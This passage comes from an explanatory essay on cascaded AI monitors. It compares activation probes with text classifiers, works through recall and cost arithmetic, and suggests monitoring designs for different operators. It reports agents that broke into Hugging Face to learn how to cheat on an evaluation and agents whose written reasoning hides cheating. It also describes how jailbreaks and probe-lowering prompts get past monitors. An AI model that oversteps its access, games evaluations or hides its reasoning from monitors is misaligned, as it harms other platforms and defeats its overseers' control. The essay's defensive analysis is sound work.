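One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. At the rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is about what you'd expect if the new system were no better than they were. Even at the oldest system's rate, which would give 3.7, the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the rounds. The trial is good evidence that a system that needs much less compute can still be hard to break, but weak evidence that the new system is harder to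 break than the previous one.

The paid attackers' failure to find a universal jailbreak calls for similar caution. They found none for the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside that programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues earlier warned that probes may be easier to attack directly. We can't tell from the red-teaming which view is right, because people attacked the whole system and not the probe alone.

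### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of monitor differently in their study of cyberattack prompts to Gemini. In their cascade, a probe score below a lower threshold means "harmless" and a score above an upper threshold means "harmful". A prompted Gemini model decides only the cases in between.

Since the probe can raise an alarm by itself, recall is no longer a simple product. Let $H$ be the share of harmful cases above the upper threshold, $M$ the share between the thresholds, and $R_2$ the text monitor's recall on those middle cases:

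$$\text{recall} = H + M R_2$$

Suppose 60% of harmful prompts score above the probe's upper threshold, 38% fall between the two thresholds and 2% fall below the lower one. If the text monitor catches 90% of the middle group, the cascade catches 94.2% of harmful prompts. Sending the top 98% to the text monitor would catch 88.2%, assuming it also catches 90% of that larger group. The drawback of the cascade is that nobody checks the probe's most confident alarms, so the upper threshold has to be high enough that few harmless prompts exceed it.

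The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when about 8% of cases were sent to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that outperformed Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that corresponds to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash if they are of average length, so the two results probably describe different settings.

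The margins of error are wide, so it is less certain that the cascade is more accurate than Flash than that it is about as accurate for a small fraction of the price. Many operators would be happy with similar accuracy at that price. The cascade also shares some of the probe's failures on unfamiliar prompts. If an attacker's story lowers the probe's score enough, the cascade won't send the prompt to Flash.

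### Layers for agents

Agents raise a different problem, because the model itself may do something nobody asked for. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

A few months before that, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents with a text monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can uncover misconduct, but it comes too late to stop an agent in the middle of a break-in.

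The system that OpenAI described on October 29, 2026 is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. Its activation probes, reviewing model and investigative agent are followed by another layer of automated investigation, and then by people. The usual reason for this order is that each layer handles fewer cases than the one before and can devote more resources to each.

In a hypothetical example, probes send 5% of a million sessions to the reviewing model, which gets 50,000. It sends 2% of those, or 1,000, to the investigating agent, and the agent sends a tenth of those, or 100, to the next layer. A company can afford to spend a thousand times more on each of those 100 cases than on an ordinary review.

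But each layer can also filter out real problems. Four layers that each pass on 95% of the true cases they receive will together catch 81%, so the early layers need low thresholds. The operator also needs a way to find out what the probes miss, because the later layers receive only what the probes pass on.

One way to estimate how many sessions with misconduct the probes miss is to have the reviewing model audit a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose 4,000 sessions contain misconduct in the cascade where the probes have 95% recall and the reviewing model has 90%. The probes would miss 200 of them. A 5% sample of unflagged sessions would include about 10 of those, and the reviewing model would recognise about nine. Dividing nine by 5% and then by 90% gives an estimate of 200 missed sessions.

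The sample raises recall only slightly, from 85.5% to 85.7%, and nearly doubles the reviewing model's compute, from 1.25% to 2.44% of the main model's. It is still worth running as a measurement, though the estimate covers only misconduct that the reviewing model can recognise.

The same limitation can cause a cascade to dismiss its most valuable alarms. If a probe correctly detects that an agent is cheating but the agent's reasoning looks innocent, a reviewing model that reads only the transcript may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm. Anthropic's weighted score gives some protection against this, since a probe logit of +4 and a classifier logit of −3 still combine to +0.85. The upper threshold in the Gemini cascade has a similar effect, because the text monitor cannot overrule the alarms with the highest probe scores.

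For agents, it is better to give the later layers evidence beyond the transcript. An investigator with access to files and system logs might find that a test had changed, even if the agent never mentioned it. Where that isn't possible, an operator should at least keep the strongest probe alarms that the text monitor dismissed and have a person review some of them.

### Which design suits which operator

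**A customer using a closed model through an API** can monitor only text. A cascade can still save money, with a small text classifier in place of the probe. If the small classifier uses 2% of the main model's compute and passes on 5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses 25%, the total averages 3.25% of the main model's compute. The small classifier can screen for topic instead of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions an OpenAI safeguard in which a fast classifier only determines whether content relates to biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines the content that does. A topic filter like this passes on many harmless homework questions, but it may also catch a disguised attack that is still recognisably about biology. Customers should also consider a text monitor from a different developer than the main model's, to reduce the chance of shared blind spots.

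**A company hosting an open-weight model** can use either kind of monitor. A small text classifier is probably the best choice if traffic is low, but a probe followed by a text monitor makes more sense when there is a lot of it. If its privacy rules allow it to send exchanges to an outside service, the company can rent the text monitor through an API and pay only for the few per cent that the probe passes on.

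A host that can't send conversations elsewhere could use a prompted probe, like those Tillman and Mossing tested, as the second check. This avoids running a second model, but both checks would depend on the same model, so they would be less independent than a probe and a separate text monitor.

The host should also plan for model updates. After an update, it can send more traffic to the text monitor until it has retested the probe and set a new threshold. A host with only a probe can't do this, so if it learns that the old threshold no longer works, it has to choose between running the new model with a doubtful monitor and delaying the update.

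**A frontier developer** controls the model, the engine and the training, and has enough traffic to justify building probes. It probably needs two systems, one for misuse by customers and one for its own agents. The customer system has to act during a reply and keep refusals rare, and the combination in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is the best-documented design for that. The agent system should be closer to OpenAI's layers, with investigators who can look beyond the transcript and people who can stop an agent.

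Of the three, only the developer can also make the monitors unreliable through training. Google's run is a reason not to penalize written reasoning that a text monitor will later read. The same caution should apply to probe scores, because if a developer trains a model to lower them, a low score may no longer mean what it did before.
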